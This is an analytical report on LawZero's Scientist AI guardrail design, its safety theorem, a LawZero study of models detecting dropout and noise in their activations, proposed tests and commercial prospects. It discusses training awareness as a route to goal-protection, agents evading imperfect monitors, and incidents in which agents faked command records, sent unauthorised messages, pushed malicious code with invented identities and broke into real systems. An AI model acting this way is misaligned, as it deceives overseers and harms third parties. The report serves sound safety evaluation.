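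Predicting the effects of the system's own answers is even harder. LawZero assumes that the causal mechanisms at work in the future already operated in the past. This holds for physics, but people's reactions to a widely trusted AI forecaster may not have close precedents, and the guardrail has to predict those reactions before the first release. LawZero suggests creating small test situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the data.

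An online note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, raises a more general objection to an earlier theorem from Bengio's group. The theorem appeared in a 2025 conference paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and concerns a guardrail that considers every theory that fits the data well and estimates risk from the one predicting the most harm. With high probability, the true risk is no greater than that estimate. According to the abstract on Mila's website, the guardrail would calculate this upper limit on risk while the AI was running, and the long-term goal was a guarantee that would apply in every context.

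The 2025 theorem assumes that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. If that assumption is false, the theorem provides no guarantee, not even an approximate one. According to the note, checking the assumption would mean checking that the system understands the world well enough to recognise harm, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

The July theorem partly avoids this objection because it measures danger by the ideal posterior, whether or not that posterior is right about the world. This makes its conclusion weaker. In its case for accuracy, LawZero still assumes that a correct model is available, on the grounds that language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific theory. But a system that can express the right theory may still fail to find it with limited data and computing power.

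### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only dangerous tendencies inside a single Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, attacks through cleverly written questions, or attempts to rig the training data or starting probabilities so that an honest posterior leads to harm. Bengio and his co-authors have not analysed what happens when several Predictors interact.

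The safety case also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, and it is easy to end up with one. For example, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest.

The exclusion of isolated mistakes matters most for the guardrail, LawZero's first planned use. LawZero argues that harm requires many coordinated errors inside the Predictor. This offers little protection against an agent that searches through many plans, because the agent can supply the coordination itself by finding plans that exploit random errors. Bengio accepts much of this. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because there is always some way around an imperfect guardrail.

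### If the guardrail is as intelligent as the agent

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some AI models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. This rules out a guarantee that a guardrail will work on every possible agent. They grant that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, so the result does not show that a guardrail would fail on the agents companies sell today. The July paper, published a year later, does not cite their work.

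Ball and colleagues also apply their argument directly to Scientist AI. In the February 2025 plan, Bengio and his colleagues accepted that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Ball and colleagues question why anyone would then run the untrusted AI, since the trusted system would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run. They make a similar point about using one Scientist AI to check experiments proposed by another. If Scientist AI is as trustworthy as its designers hope, it is unclear why the one proposing the experiments needs a checker.

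The second question has a fairly good answer. A trustworthy system can still make mistakes, and the part of Scientist AI that proposes ideas doesn't have to be trustworthy. The first question is harder. Part of the answer is that a Predictor does not complete tasks by itself, so a company that already has a capable agent would lose something by switching it off. Recognising a dangerous action may also take less skill than carrying out a whole project. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm.

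He also said in the same interview that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. The two statements are compatible if a specialised guardrail can match the agent's understanding of harm with a smaller network, but nobody has shown this for a very capable agent. If the guardrail needs to be equally large, training both would take roughly twice the computing power, a figure that Rob Wiblin, the host, proposed and Bengio accepted. Wiblin suggested that even a weaker guardrail would be useful because it would judge the agent independently. A company that uses a copy of its agent as the monitor has to trust the system it is checking.

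Bengio largely concedes the objection in his longer-term answer, which is to replace the untrusted agent with one built from the Predictor. The same network would choose actions and estimate their harm. Because LawZero would train both abilities together, it could discourage the network from choosing actions in areas where its harm estimates are uncertain. This would remove the outside adversary, but also the independence that makes a separate guardrail attractive, since one misunderstanding could affect both the choice of an action and the estimate of its harm.

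## Evidence from experiments

The only experiment among LawZero's listed publications tests ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. There is no known published test of the Predictor, the guardrail or the method for rewriting training data. The July 2026 safety paper outlines several experiments that could test its assumptions, but no results from them are known.

LawZero's research page listed three papers in late November 2026. Two, the February 2025 plan and the non-technical overview, describe the design, and the third reports the experiment. The page did not list the July safety paper, so it is incomplete, and staff may have published other tests elsewhere.

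### A study of disturbed activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network passes from layer to layer as it processes text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can tell when somebody has disturbed these numbers. All six researchers, including Bengio, work at LawZero.

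The researchers used two kinds of random disturbance. Dropout sets some activations to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. At a dropout rate of 20%, each activation has a 1 in 5 chance of becoming zero, and the others grow by a quarter. Gaussian noise adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every activation. Developers have long used dropout during training to make networks more robust, and they switch it off when the model is in use. They sometimes add noise to a model in use, for example to make its output more varied.

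Other researchers had already pushed a model's activations in a meaningful direction, such as toward a concept, and asked the model about it. Those results are hard to interpret because the push also makes the model more likely to produce related words. Random disturbances avoid this problem because they have no topic.

The study covers eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. An earlier version covered only Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. Each test had at least 1,000 trials, which keeps the sampling error below about 1.6 percentage points. The models could not reason in writing before answering, and the researchers took the most probable next word as the answer.

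### Finding the disturbed sentence

In the first test, the prompt contained two sentences. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of them and asked the model which one they had disturbed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model's accuracy reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. Most models still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

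The researchers checked whether a disturbance simply draws the model toward the affected sentence, whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer about half the time, so a model that always picked it would have scored about 50%. Every model scored above 95% over a range of disturbance strengths. For Qwen3-32B, the range was a dropout rate of 18% to 54%, and stronger dropout began to damage its answers. For most models, the researchers also ruled out that the disturbed sentence merely looked like less probable text.

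Olmo's developers have published versions of the model from each stage of its training, so the researchers could see when the ability appeared. The version that had only been through pretraining already did better than chance, and every later version exceeded 95%. A network can therefore acquire the ability without any reinforcement learning, so LawZero's Predictor might acquire it too.

The second test used one sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbance, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. They still rarely answered "yes" when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so they had not simply become more agreeable.

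Gemma, Llama and Olmo did worse on this test. Olmo rarely reported a disturbance, though it could locate one with high accuracy when given two sentences to compare. Fornasiere and colleagues found that Olmo's later training had made it more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer, including whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. An auditor who relied on Olmo's direct answers would therefore underestimate what it could detect.

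### Telling dropout from noise

Naming the disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B usually answered "dropout", whichever disturbance the researchers had applied. At the weakest settings, it was right in 95.8% of dropout trials and 4.4% of noise trials, an average of 50.1%, no better than guessing. At the strongest settings, the figures were 99.0% and 14.5%, an average of about 57%.

The result was clearer with the synonyms "masking" and "jitter". Qwen3-32B had no strong preference between these words, and its accuracy on noise reached 86.7%. The researchers then tried 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. Qwen3.8-27B also did better as the disturbances grew stronger. The accuracy of the other six models did not rise steadily for both disturbances.

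Most models improved when the prompt included a few labelled examples, and three averaged above 75%. Llama stayed near chance. The researchers then swapped the labels in the examples, labelling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". They compare this to the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word such as "blue" printed in green. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B still learned from the swapped labels, but less well than from the correct ones. Swapping made much less difference to Qwen3-32B when the labels were X and Y.

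This suggests that these two models already connected the words with the right disturbances. The result is strange because none of the eight models had undergone either disturbance in training, according to their technical documentation. A simple classifier could easily tell dropout from noise by reading the activations, so the activations contain the necessary information. Fornasiere and colleagues do not know how a model connects that information to the words.

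### Why LawZero worries about training awareness

If developers use dropout only in training, a network that can recognise it has a clue about whether it is being trained. LawZero's researchers call this possibility training awareness. A model that had learned a goal its developers would try to remove could protect that goal by giving the expected answers whenever it detected dropout, and pursue the goal when dropout was absent. Developers can hide other clues by making training prompts look like ordinary requests, but this would not hide dropout, which does not depend on the prompt.

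This would hinder correcting a model more than catching it. Safety testers normally run a model with dropout switched off, as its users do, so a model that relied only on this clue would visibly misbehave in their tests. Further training with dropout might then fail to fix the problem, because the model would behave well throughout. Developers can easily avoid this by not using dropout or by leaving it on all the time. Many recent language models already omit it, though Microsoft used it for a large model in 2026.

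The study tests only the first step in this scenario. No model behaved better or worse because of a disturbance, and none had learned to associate dropout with training. The researchers also disturbed only selected sentences, so the model could compare them with undisturbed text in the same prompt. Dropout in training usually affects the whole input, which may make it harder to recognise. Fornasiere and colleagues say the next question is whether models trained with dropout recognise it better.

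More direct evidence that models can tell training from use comes from AI companies. The study quotes Anthropic's June 2026 report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Models could do this from the content of their tasks, without relying on dropout.

The activation study provides almost no evidence about whether Scientist AI would work, but it does suggest a precaution for training the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests that adding controlled noise during training might make dangerous Predictors less common. If LawZero added the noise to activations and removed it before release, it could give the network the clue that the activation study warns about. Adding noise to the weight updates instead might not have this side effect, but the study did not test that.

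### What LawZero has not tested in public

The most basic experiment missing from the July paper is a test of contextualization. LawZero could train two small models on the same documents, rewriting the documents for only one of them, and compare how well the models separate true claims from popular ones.

There are also no known results on whether a prototype's probabilities are calibrated. LawZero could check this with a few thousand statements it already knew to be true or false, provided the answers were not in the training data. Harm prediction would need a separate test, because a system could be well calibrated on chemistry and still misjudge what an AI agent's next command would do. That test could start with records of past agent actions whose outcomes are known.

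Patriquin wrote in July 2026 that Scientist AI "isn't prone to sycophancy" and has no desire to protect its own operation. His article cites no test, so these claims are best read as describing what LawZero intends. Sycophancy would be simple to test by asking for the probability of a claim, then asking again after adding that the user firmly believes it. The probability should hardly change if the user has no relevant knowledge, although an expert's opinion may be evidence.

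Benchmarks could have filled some of these gaps. When LawZero (2025) announced the Gates Foundation's grant in August 2025, it mentioned drug discovery and other scientific research as possible uses of Scientist AI, but did not name a benchmark or say what one would measure. Fifteen months later, no benchmark from the grant is known. The money may have supported unfinished work. Some of it may also have gone to theory, since Bengio and his co-authors thank the Gates Foundation in the July paper.

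The July paper cites a 2022 study, co-written by Bengio, as an early example of training a neural network to approximate a posterior. The network learned to propose diagrams of causes and effects, favouring those that the data made more probable. This supports the idea that neural networks can approximate Bayesian reasoning on small, well-defined problems, but leaves open whether the approach can handle millions of statements in ordinary language.

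### The experiments that LawZero proposes

When LawZero released the July paper, it said the paper proposed concrete experiments to test its assumptions. Most of the proposals are a few sentences long and have no sample sizes or pass marks. The paper describes the failing result for the two tests of dangerous Predictors. For the other tests, the failing result in this table follows from the assumption being tested.

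| Proposed test | Assumption | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Give an existing language model further training with contextualized data and the Predictor's objective | LawZero's method makes a model safer and better at reasoning | No gain over ordinary training |
| Compare the probability of a claim with the probability that a source would make it, and inspect the Explainer's statements | Facts about the world explain most of what people write | The Predictor believes whatever sources usually say, or the Explainer mostly cites other people's claims |
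| Reword, translate or contradict a statement | The Predictor understands what statements mean | Its probabilities depend on the wording or break the rules of logic |
| Measure confident errors as training continues | Confident errors become rare | Their share stops falling |
| Search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar scores | Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy | The search finds many |
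| Check whether the signals that guide training also identify dangerous Predictors | Training does not favour dangerous Predictors by accident | The signals identify them well |

The language model experiment is probably the cheapest, because LawZero could start from a free model. To separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the new objective, LawZero would need at least four versions: one with both changes, one with only the new data, one with only the new objective, and one with neither. Success would be encouraging, but failure would be harder to interpret because LawZero could attribute it to goals left over from the original model.

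### Testing whether the Predictor understands "true"

The tests of meaning use pairs of statements that differ in one respect. For example, a Predictor that gives 80% to "this drug lowers blood pressure" should give about 80% to a French translation, and 20% to the claim that the drug does not lower blood pressure. It should never rate pneumonia more likely than a lung infection of any kind, because pneumonia is a lung infection.

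These checks are useful but too easy to pass. A Predictor that repeated a common medical myth in every language, and consistently denied its opposite, would still score very well on them. The comparison between a claim and its sources has the same problem, because the two probabilities should be close wherever the sources are reliable.

The most informative cases are those where people were confidently wrong and the measurements already showed it. Suppose most doctors in the training data recommend a treatment, but the data also include trials in which patients who received it died more often. A Predictor that has learned to estimate truth should give a low probability to the claim that the treatment helps patients and a high probability to the claim that doctors will recommend it. If it gives both claims a high probability, it has probably learned to imitate experts.

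Bengio and his co-authors propose a similar test. They would give the Predictor statements from fields where the training data consist almost entirely of what people said, and ask whether the statements are true. This test is important because most of what LawZero wants to predict, including people's intentions and the risks of new technology, falls in such fields. It is hard to score because in many of these cases nobody knows the right answer.

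### Looking for dangerous Predictors

The safety theorem's bound is the product of R<sub>shell</sub> and C<sub>bad</sub>. R<sub>shell</sub> is the share of dangerous Predictors among random networks of similar accuracy, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and his co-authors suggest training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores.

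If LawZero trained 1,000 networks and found 50 dangerous ones, the product of the two numbers would have to be around 5% or more. That would seriously weaken the safety case, although the experiment would not show which number was too large. If LawZero found none, it could only say with 95% confidence that the true share was below about 0.3%. The paper's illustrative figure is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>, and no feasible number of training runs could establish a bound that low. Bengio and his co-authors accept that such experiments can refute the claim but cannot confirm it.

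If the researchers find a dangerous network only after a long, deliberate search, they have shown that such networks exist, but not that training often produces them. They could instead sample networks at random, but almost none would be accurate enough to compare with a trained Predictor. The July paper suggests using methods from statistical physics to sample the rare networks that are accurate enough.

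The paper's definition of danger depends on the ideal posterior, so nobody can apply it exactly to a real Predictor. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing a Predictor in a small artificial world. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are only about a million possible combinations, so a computer could calculate every correct probability. Researchers could then measure confident errors directly and check whether many answers that each pass the guardrail add up to an unacceptable risk. However, a world this simple may not contain anything like the elaborate deception that worries LawZero.

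The last test in the table concerns whether training might accidentally favour dangerous networks. Training adjusts a network using signals such as gradients, which show how small changes to the network would affect its score. Suppose 1% of networks with a given score are dangerous, but 20% of those with a certain pattern of gradients are. Training that happened to favour the pattern could make dangerous networks up to 20 times more common. If LawZero found no such pattern, it would have some evidence that C<sub>bad</sub> is small.

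LawZero expects truly dangerous Predictors to be too rare to collect, so it would have to run this test on substitutes, such as networks that underestimate one particular kind of risk. The result would depend on how closely the substitutes resembled dangerous Predictors.

### Gaps in the proposals

The July paper does not propose a direct test of consequence invariance, the rule that training must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The paper's example of a marker on a number line could serve as a partial test. Left and right are equivalent in that world, so if LawZero trained 100 networks, about as many should pull the marker left as right. If 90 pulled it to the right, something in the training would be favouring an outcome. Passing this test would provide little evidence about catastrophes, which lack such a symmetry.

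None of the proposals compares LawZero's guardrail with the monitors that AI companies already use, even though Patriquin reported that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. A useful comparison would give each system the same record of agent actions and the same computing power, then count the harmful actions each missed and the harmless ones each blocked. It should also let an agent try repeatedly to get past each system, since the safety case offers the least protection against repeated attempts.

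### Which results bear on Scientist AI

No published result tests LawZero's design. The experiments on finding and reporting a disturbance are relevant to one premise behind it, that a network could behave well in training and differently afterwards. They make one way this could happen more plausible, but they do not show that it has happened that way in any model. The experiments on naming the disturbance, and the finding that Olmo tends to answer "no", are evidence only about the language models in the study.

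Most of the proposed experiments would also test premises, such as whether dangerous Predictors are rare. Training an existing language model further would come closest to testing the design itself, because it would use both the rewritten data and the new objective. LawZero could do this at a modest scale long before it finished Scientist AI.

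## Evidence from the record: what has been delivered and whether it can keep pace

Eighteen months after its launch, LawZero has published a design and a safety argument, hired staff and won promises of public money, but it has not released any part of Scientist AI. The programme has no publicly known model, code, dataset, benchmark or pilot project. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

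### Promises and deliveries

LawZero has rarely put dates on its technical aims, so it is hard to say whether it is late. Its launch announcement set no deadlines. The table compares its main plans with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Date | Plan | Source | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Build non-agentic AI that could oversee agents, help scientists and clarify AI's risks | LawZero | An overview of the design, a formal safety argument and a study of ordinary language models, but no system |
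| August 2025 | Develop safety benchmarks and algorithms with a Gates Foundation grant | LawZero | No benchmark, and no finished algorithm for rewriting training data |
| February 2026 | Raise money to grow to more than 200 staff | Solomon, reported by Hemmadi | Up to C$300 million promised; about 40 staff in July |
| July 2026 | Build a guardrail that attaches to existing models | Patriquin | No product, pilot or customer |
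| July 2026 | Train and evaluate core components at scale with computing donated by NVIDIA | LawZero | No published results |
| September 2026 | Open a Berlin office and set up computers in Canada with Hypertec and 5C | Riehl | No reported opening of either |
| 2027 | Demonstrate the first working products | Be Giant | Not yet due |

LawZero has done better at raising money than at showing technical results. The missing benchmark is the most surprising gap, because LawZero could build one without finishing Scientist AI.

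In late November, LawZero's research page had nothing to download. The page is incomplete, so a small code repository could exist without being listed there. A released model or a trial with a company would be much harder to miss. LawZero announced a grant, a donation of computing power and a new member of its advisory council, so it would probably also have announced its first user.

Bengio's own wording also suggests that Scientist AI is still a specification. *AI Safety*, a September article he wrote with Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, refers to the "Scientist AI design requirements" (Lu and Bengio, 2026). But it also calls the Predictor "a trained supervisory model", which could mean that it has already been trained.

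Other descriptions could also easily lead a reader to conclude that Scientist AI already exists. At the launch, LawZero called it "a practical, effective and more secure alternative" to today's agents, although it had no system to compare with them. Be Giant writes, in the present tense, that Scientist AI "has no goals of its own". Desmarais was more careful in *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer*, reporting that Bengio's team was developing it.

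LawZero has gone a year and a half without a public prototype, which is not necessarily a bad sign. It started with about 15 researchers, and it makes sense to work out a safety argument before building the system it applies to. The staff may also have prototypes they have not shown, since they are developing products for sale. But researchers can train a very small language model in a few days, so LawZero could have shown a toy Predictor by now if it had the data. The unfinished method for rewriting that data is probably the main obstacle.

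The 2027 demonstration could settle some of this, depending on how LawZero runs it. If LawZero picks the examples, even a poor system could look good. The demonstration would be much more informative if LawZero let outsiders choose a few hundred past agent actions, some harmful and some harmless, and published every probability the system gave.

### Who might use it

In July 2026, LawZero had not decided what to sell. Catherine Saine told Patriquin that LawZero saw "multiple pathways" to use, and the article describes three that remain hopes: a guardrail for existing models, a partnership with companies such as Cohere, and a complete model of its own.

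The guardrail is the immediate goal. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, that it interrupts an essential service, and that it opens a new security hole. Ordinary code would compare these estimates with preset limits. It could then let the agent proceed, ask for a different plan, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

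Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems that the guardrail would monitor. Neither company is known to have agreed to this, but LawZero might not need their permission. A hospital that uses Claude to manage its records, for example, could put the guardrail between the agent and the records to check each action before it took effect. But the guardrail would then have access only to the agent's actions, not to the model's activations and perhaps not to its full written reasoning.

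Saine also hopes that companies such as Cohere will build LawZero's core method into their products. Cohere would be a natural first partner because it already sells AI to businesses and governments. Patriquin puts its valuation at US$6.8 billion. Joëlle Pineau, now a senior executive at Cohere, co-supervised the doctorate of LawZero's head of research and development.

Cohere has also been expanding in Germany, the other country that has promised LawZero money. BetaKit's *Cohere goes Deutsch* relayed a newspaper report that Cohere was in talks to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and that the German government would become a leading customer. The Logic later reported that Solomon had promoted a deal to strengthen Cohere's position in Germany at a press conference in Berlin. So the same two governments support Cohere and LawZero, but the two organisations have no known agreement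 with each other.

What a partnership could achieve depends on how much Cohere is willing to change. Adding a guardrail to a finished Cohere model would be fairly easy. Using LawZero's full method would mean training a new model from scratch on rewritten data, and Cohere would have to pay for that before anyone had shown that the method works.

The third route is the least certain. Saine told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" LawZero would have a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. People use those products to write, program and carry out tasks, so a rival would have to include an agent built on the Predictor. LawZero's safety case does not cover such agents.

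LawZero's existing agreements cover the support it receives. Mila is its operating partner, NVIDIA has donated computing, Hypertec and 5C are to help build its computer infrastructure, and two governments have committed funding. None of these agreements is known to require anyone to use Scientist AI. Solomon has said that Ottawa intends to collaborate with LawZero, but no federal department has announced that it will try the guardrail.

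### Who expects it to work

Bengio is the most prominent optimist. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He had come to think that developers could build capable systems safely on top of an honest core model with no agenda, though he credited no single breakthrough for the change. He was increasingly confident that this could be done in "a reasonable number of years", which he did not specify, and before goal-seeking systems became powerful enough to cause terrible harm.

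This is Bengio's judgement of his own design, not a measurement. LawZero published its safety theorem six months after the interview, but there are still no public tests of the design. Bengio's opinion deserves some weight because he knows neural networks as well as anyone and had been publicly pessimistic about AI safety. It would deserve more if other specialists had studied the design and become more optimistic too, but he says his view is uncommon among people who work on catastrophic AI risk.

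Bengio was also more optimistic about finding a solution than about companies using it, and the two views are consistent. In September, he warned that agents' misbehaviour could get worse, and the next month he urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

LawZero's most powerful supporter is Evan Solomon. His support matters for money and access, but it is little evidence that the method works. Jonathan Barry, who wrote the Be Giant article, makes a better argument for the project. He wants AI to be controlled by the people who use and deploy it rather than by the few companies that build it. An independent guardrail could help with that even if it were no more accurate than a company's own.

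Goldman reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, which is part of the reason for building Scientist AI. Anyone who agrees with LeCun will see less need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on LawZero's design, though his view is not a criticism of the design itself. Bengio told Goldman that many leaders of the big AI companies share his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good.

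The most specific technical criticism comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a reliable guardrail has to be about as intelligent as the AI it checks. If they are right, LawZero also has the practical problem of keeping up with the AI it wants to check, which keeps getting better.

### Whether a guardrail can keep up

The case against LawZero has three premises. A guardrail must understand roughly as much as the agent it judges, agents improve within months, and LawZero has far less computing power than the companies that build agents. If all three hold, the agents will understand more than the guardrail does by the time it is ready.

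A guardrail needs to understand more when the harm is better hidden. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue. He asked it to undo this, but it could not. A guardrail would not have needed great intelligence to catch this, because it only had to notice that the reservation belonged to somebody else.

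A test by the UK AI Security Institute produced a much harder case. The agent was supposed to attack a simulated target, but it found a real public software project with a similar name. It submitted malicious code to the project to try to get systems connected to its target to install it. It then invented online identities to vouch for the code and pressed the human maintainer to accept it, even after someone pointed out that the code was harmful.

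Opening an account, proposing a change and replying to a reviewer are all normal for a programmer. To stop this agent early, a guardrail would have had to connect those steps or recognise the code as malicious. If the code is well disguised, recognising it may take nearly as much skill as writing it.

A guardrail needs accurate information, however intelligent it is. Some agents in the OpenAI incident experimented with faking their command records. A guardrail that relied on such records would be judging commands that the agent never ran. Lu and Bengio propose a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The agent could not alter these copies, so a guardrail that used them would be more reliable.

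There is much less doubt that agents are improving quickly. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

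At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If an agent can handle a 27-hour project in late 2026, its successor would be able to handle one of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. If LawZero designed its first products for the agents of 2026, those products could be out of date soon after their first demonstration.

However, METR measures how much work agents can finish, which may grow faster than the difficulty of judging what they do. A project ten times as long has many more steps, but most of them may be no harder to understand. The bigger difficulty is that harm can be spread over more steps. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the Scaffold would have to give it the relevant history each time, and picking the five suspicious messages out of seven weeks of work is itself a hard problem.

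LawZero has far less computing power than companies such as Elon Musk's xAI. If LawZero received all the promised public money and spent half of it on computing over five years, it would have about US$1.8 million a month. At an assumed price of US$2.50 an hour for each high-end chip, this would keep roughly 1,000 chips running. xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 in 2024. NVIDIA's gift will narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

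#### Starting from somebody else's model

LawZero could save most of the cost of training by starting with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The 2025 plan included this as a quick way to build a guardrail. The best open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. If the delay were six months and METR's growth rate applied to both, the open model's time horizon would be about a third of the closed model's. That is a serious handicap, but much smaller than the difference in computing power suggests. LawZero could repeat the process whenever a better open model came out.

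This shortcut gives up much of what is supposed to make Scientist AI trustworthy, because the borrowed model may already have picked up human goals. A guardrail adapted from such a model might still be useful, and LawZero's further training might improve it. But it would resemble the monitors that other companies can build from the same models, and would lack the safety case for Scientist AI.

With its present resources, LawZero can probably keep pace using an adapted guardrail or build a Predictor that fits its theory, but it will struggle to do both. It could prove the method on a small Predictor, then persuade a government or a large AI company to pay for a bigger one. Bengio's talk of raising billions more fits this approach. The small Predictor would have to be convincing, because a sponsor would be betting that its safety carries over to a system thousands of times larger.

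#### What judging costs

A guardrail may also need less compute than the agent it checks, because it estimates risk and does not have to plan or carry out the work. The difference depends on how carefully it checks. LawZero's guardrail needs two risk estimates for each action. If each estimate takes a tenth as much compute as the agent's own step, the guardrail adds 20% to the compute needed to run the agent.

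If the Explainer proposed several relevant facts each time, and an estimate took six queries instead of one, the guardrail would add 120% to the cost of running the agent. A sensible compromise would be a quick check of every action and a slow check of the most suspicious 5%, which would add about 26%. These figures are invented, but they show why LawZero will have to publish the guardrail's running cost along with its accuracy. A company might pay a quarter more for a system that handles payments, but probably not for one that drafts marketing emails.

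### Whether anyone would buy it

Companies are paying for agents because agents save labour. Bengio has called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", according to Goldman. This pressure is a serious obstacle for a non-agentic rival to ChatGPT but a smaller one for a guardrail, since a customer can buy a guardrail and keep its agents.

Customers will also want a guardrail that rarely blocks harmless actions. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1 harmless action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent has about a 61% chance of completing a 500-step task without a false alarm. For a 5,000-step task, the chance is below 1%. As agents take on longer projects, guardrails will have to make far fewer mistakes to remain tolerable. A false alarm need not end the task, because the agent can propose another action or ask a person, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless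 actions a day soon start approving everything.

Agents can also misinterpret a guardrail's output. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that took a zero-risk forecast as confirmation that it should go ahead with its original plan. The forecast came from a system unrelated to LawZero.

#### Competition from the AI companies

The companies that sell agents are building their own monitors, and they have advantages that LawZero cannot match. They can read their models' full reasoning and activations and adjust the monitor before a new model comes out. They can also include the monitor in the agent's price, so customers will need a good reason to pay for a second one.

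According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in May 2026 but did not understand how serious this was, and a broad investigation began only on 19 July. Anthropic found three incidents of its own when it reviewed old tests. Its agents had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real.

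An outside guardrail might have caught some of this sooner. It would also have avoided a conflict of interest, since a company that blocks its own agent too often makes its product worse. But OpenAI's staff saw a warning and did not act on it, so a second warning system would have helped only if it could stop the agents automatically.

Many of the failures also had cheaper remedies. Anthropic's agents got in through weak passwords and services that required no password, and the gym's booking system lacked a basic permission check. Lu and Bengio describe Scientist AI as one safeguard among several, including tighter permissions, independent checks and human approval for important decisions. This makes LawZero's task easier, because its guardrail would not have to catch everything. But a business with a limited safety budget could reasonably spend it on passwords and permissions first.

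#### Who could create demand

Insurers could change that calculation. Patriquin quotes a paper in which AIFT, an insurance technology and cybersecurity group, says the spread of AI agents has created "a new coverage problem for commercial insurance". Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and they have few for agents. A guardrail that logged its risk estimate for every action would help fill that gap, provided someone also recorded the outcomes. If insurers then offered cheaper cover to companies with a good guardrail, LawZero could offer a financial benefit to people who have never thought about AI escaping human control. No insurer is known to have made such an offer.

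Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that businesses' trust in AI was falling further behind their use of it. He compared AI with a bridge, which drivers trust because an engineer has signed the drawings, inspectors check it and a professional body can end the career of someone who gets the calculations wrong. AI has no equivalent yet. Forde's comparison supports independent checking, but it suggests that a guardrail alone would not be enough, because somebody would also have to certify it and be answerable when it failed.

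Patriquin also cites a March report by the research organisation RAND, which found that spending on AI trust and security could pay for itself by encouraging more people and companies to use AI. But much of that benefit would go to the wider economy, and a company deciding whether to buy a guardrail would count only its own share.

A law could solve this problem by requiring independent monitoring of agents in dangerous settings, such as power grids. LawZero and its competitors would then have a market almost at once. But Bengio does not expect governments to regulate in time. He and Lu propose a more modest step, in which countries agree on common ways to record incidents, near misses and the performance of safeguards. Buyers could then compare LawZero's guardrail with others on the same evidence, which would help LawZero only if its guardrail turned out to be better.

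Public purchasing is the most realistic source of early demand, because Canada and Germany already want LawZero to succeed. Cohere's experience suggests that government support brings sales slowly, even to a company with a finished product. Cohere signed a memorandum of understanding with Ottawa, but BetaKit could not establish whether any money came with it (*Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*). Cohere's sales more than doubled in 2025, to a reported annual rate of US$100 million, but that was US$350 million below what it had told investors in 2023 to expect.

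Ottawa could begin with a small trial, perhaps in one department that uses agents for routine paperwork. This would give LawZero its first real data on missed harms, false alarms and cost, at low risk to the public. Another organisation should run the evaluation, because the government has promised LawZero C$150 million and so has reason to hope for a good result.
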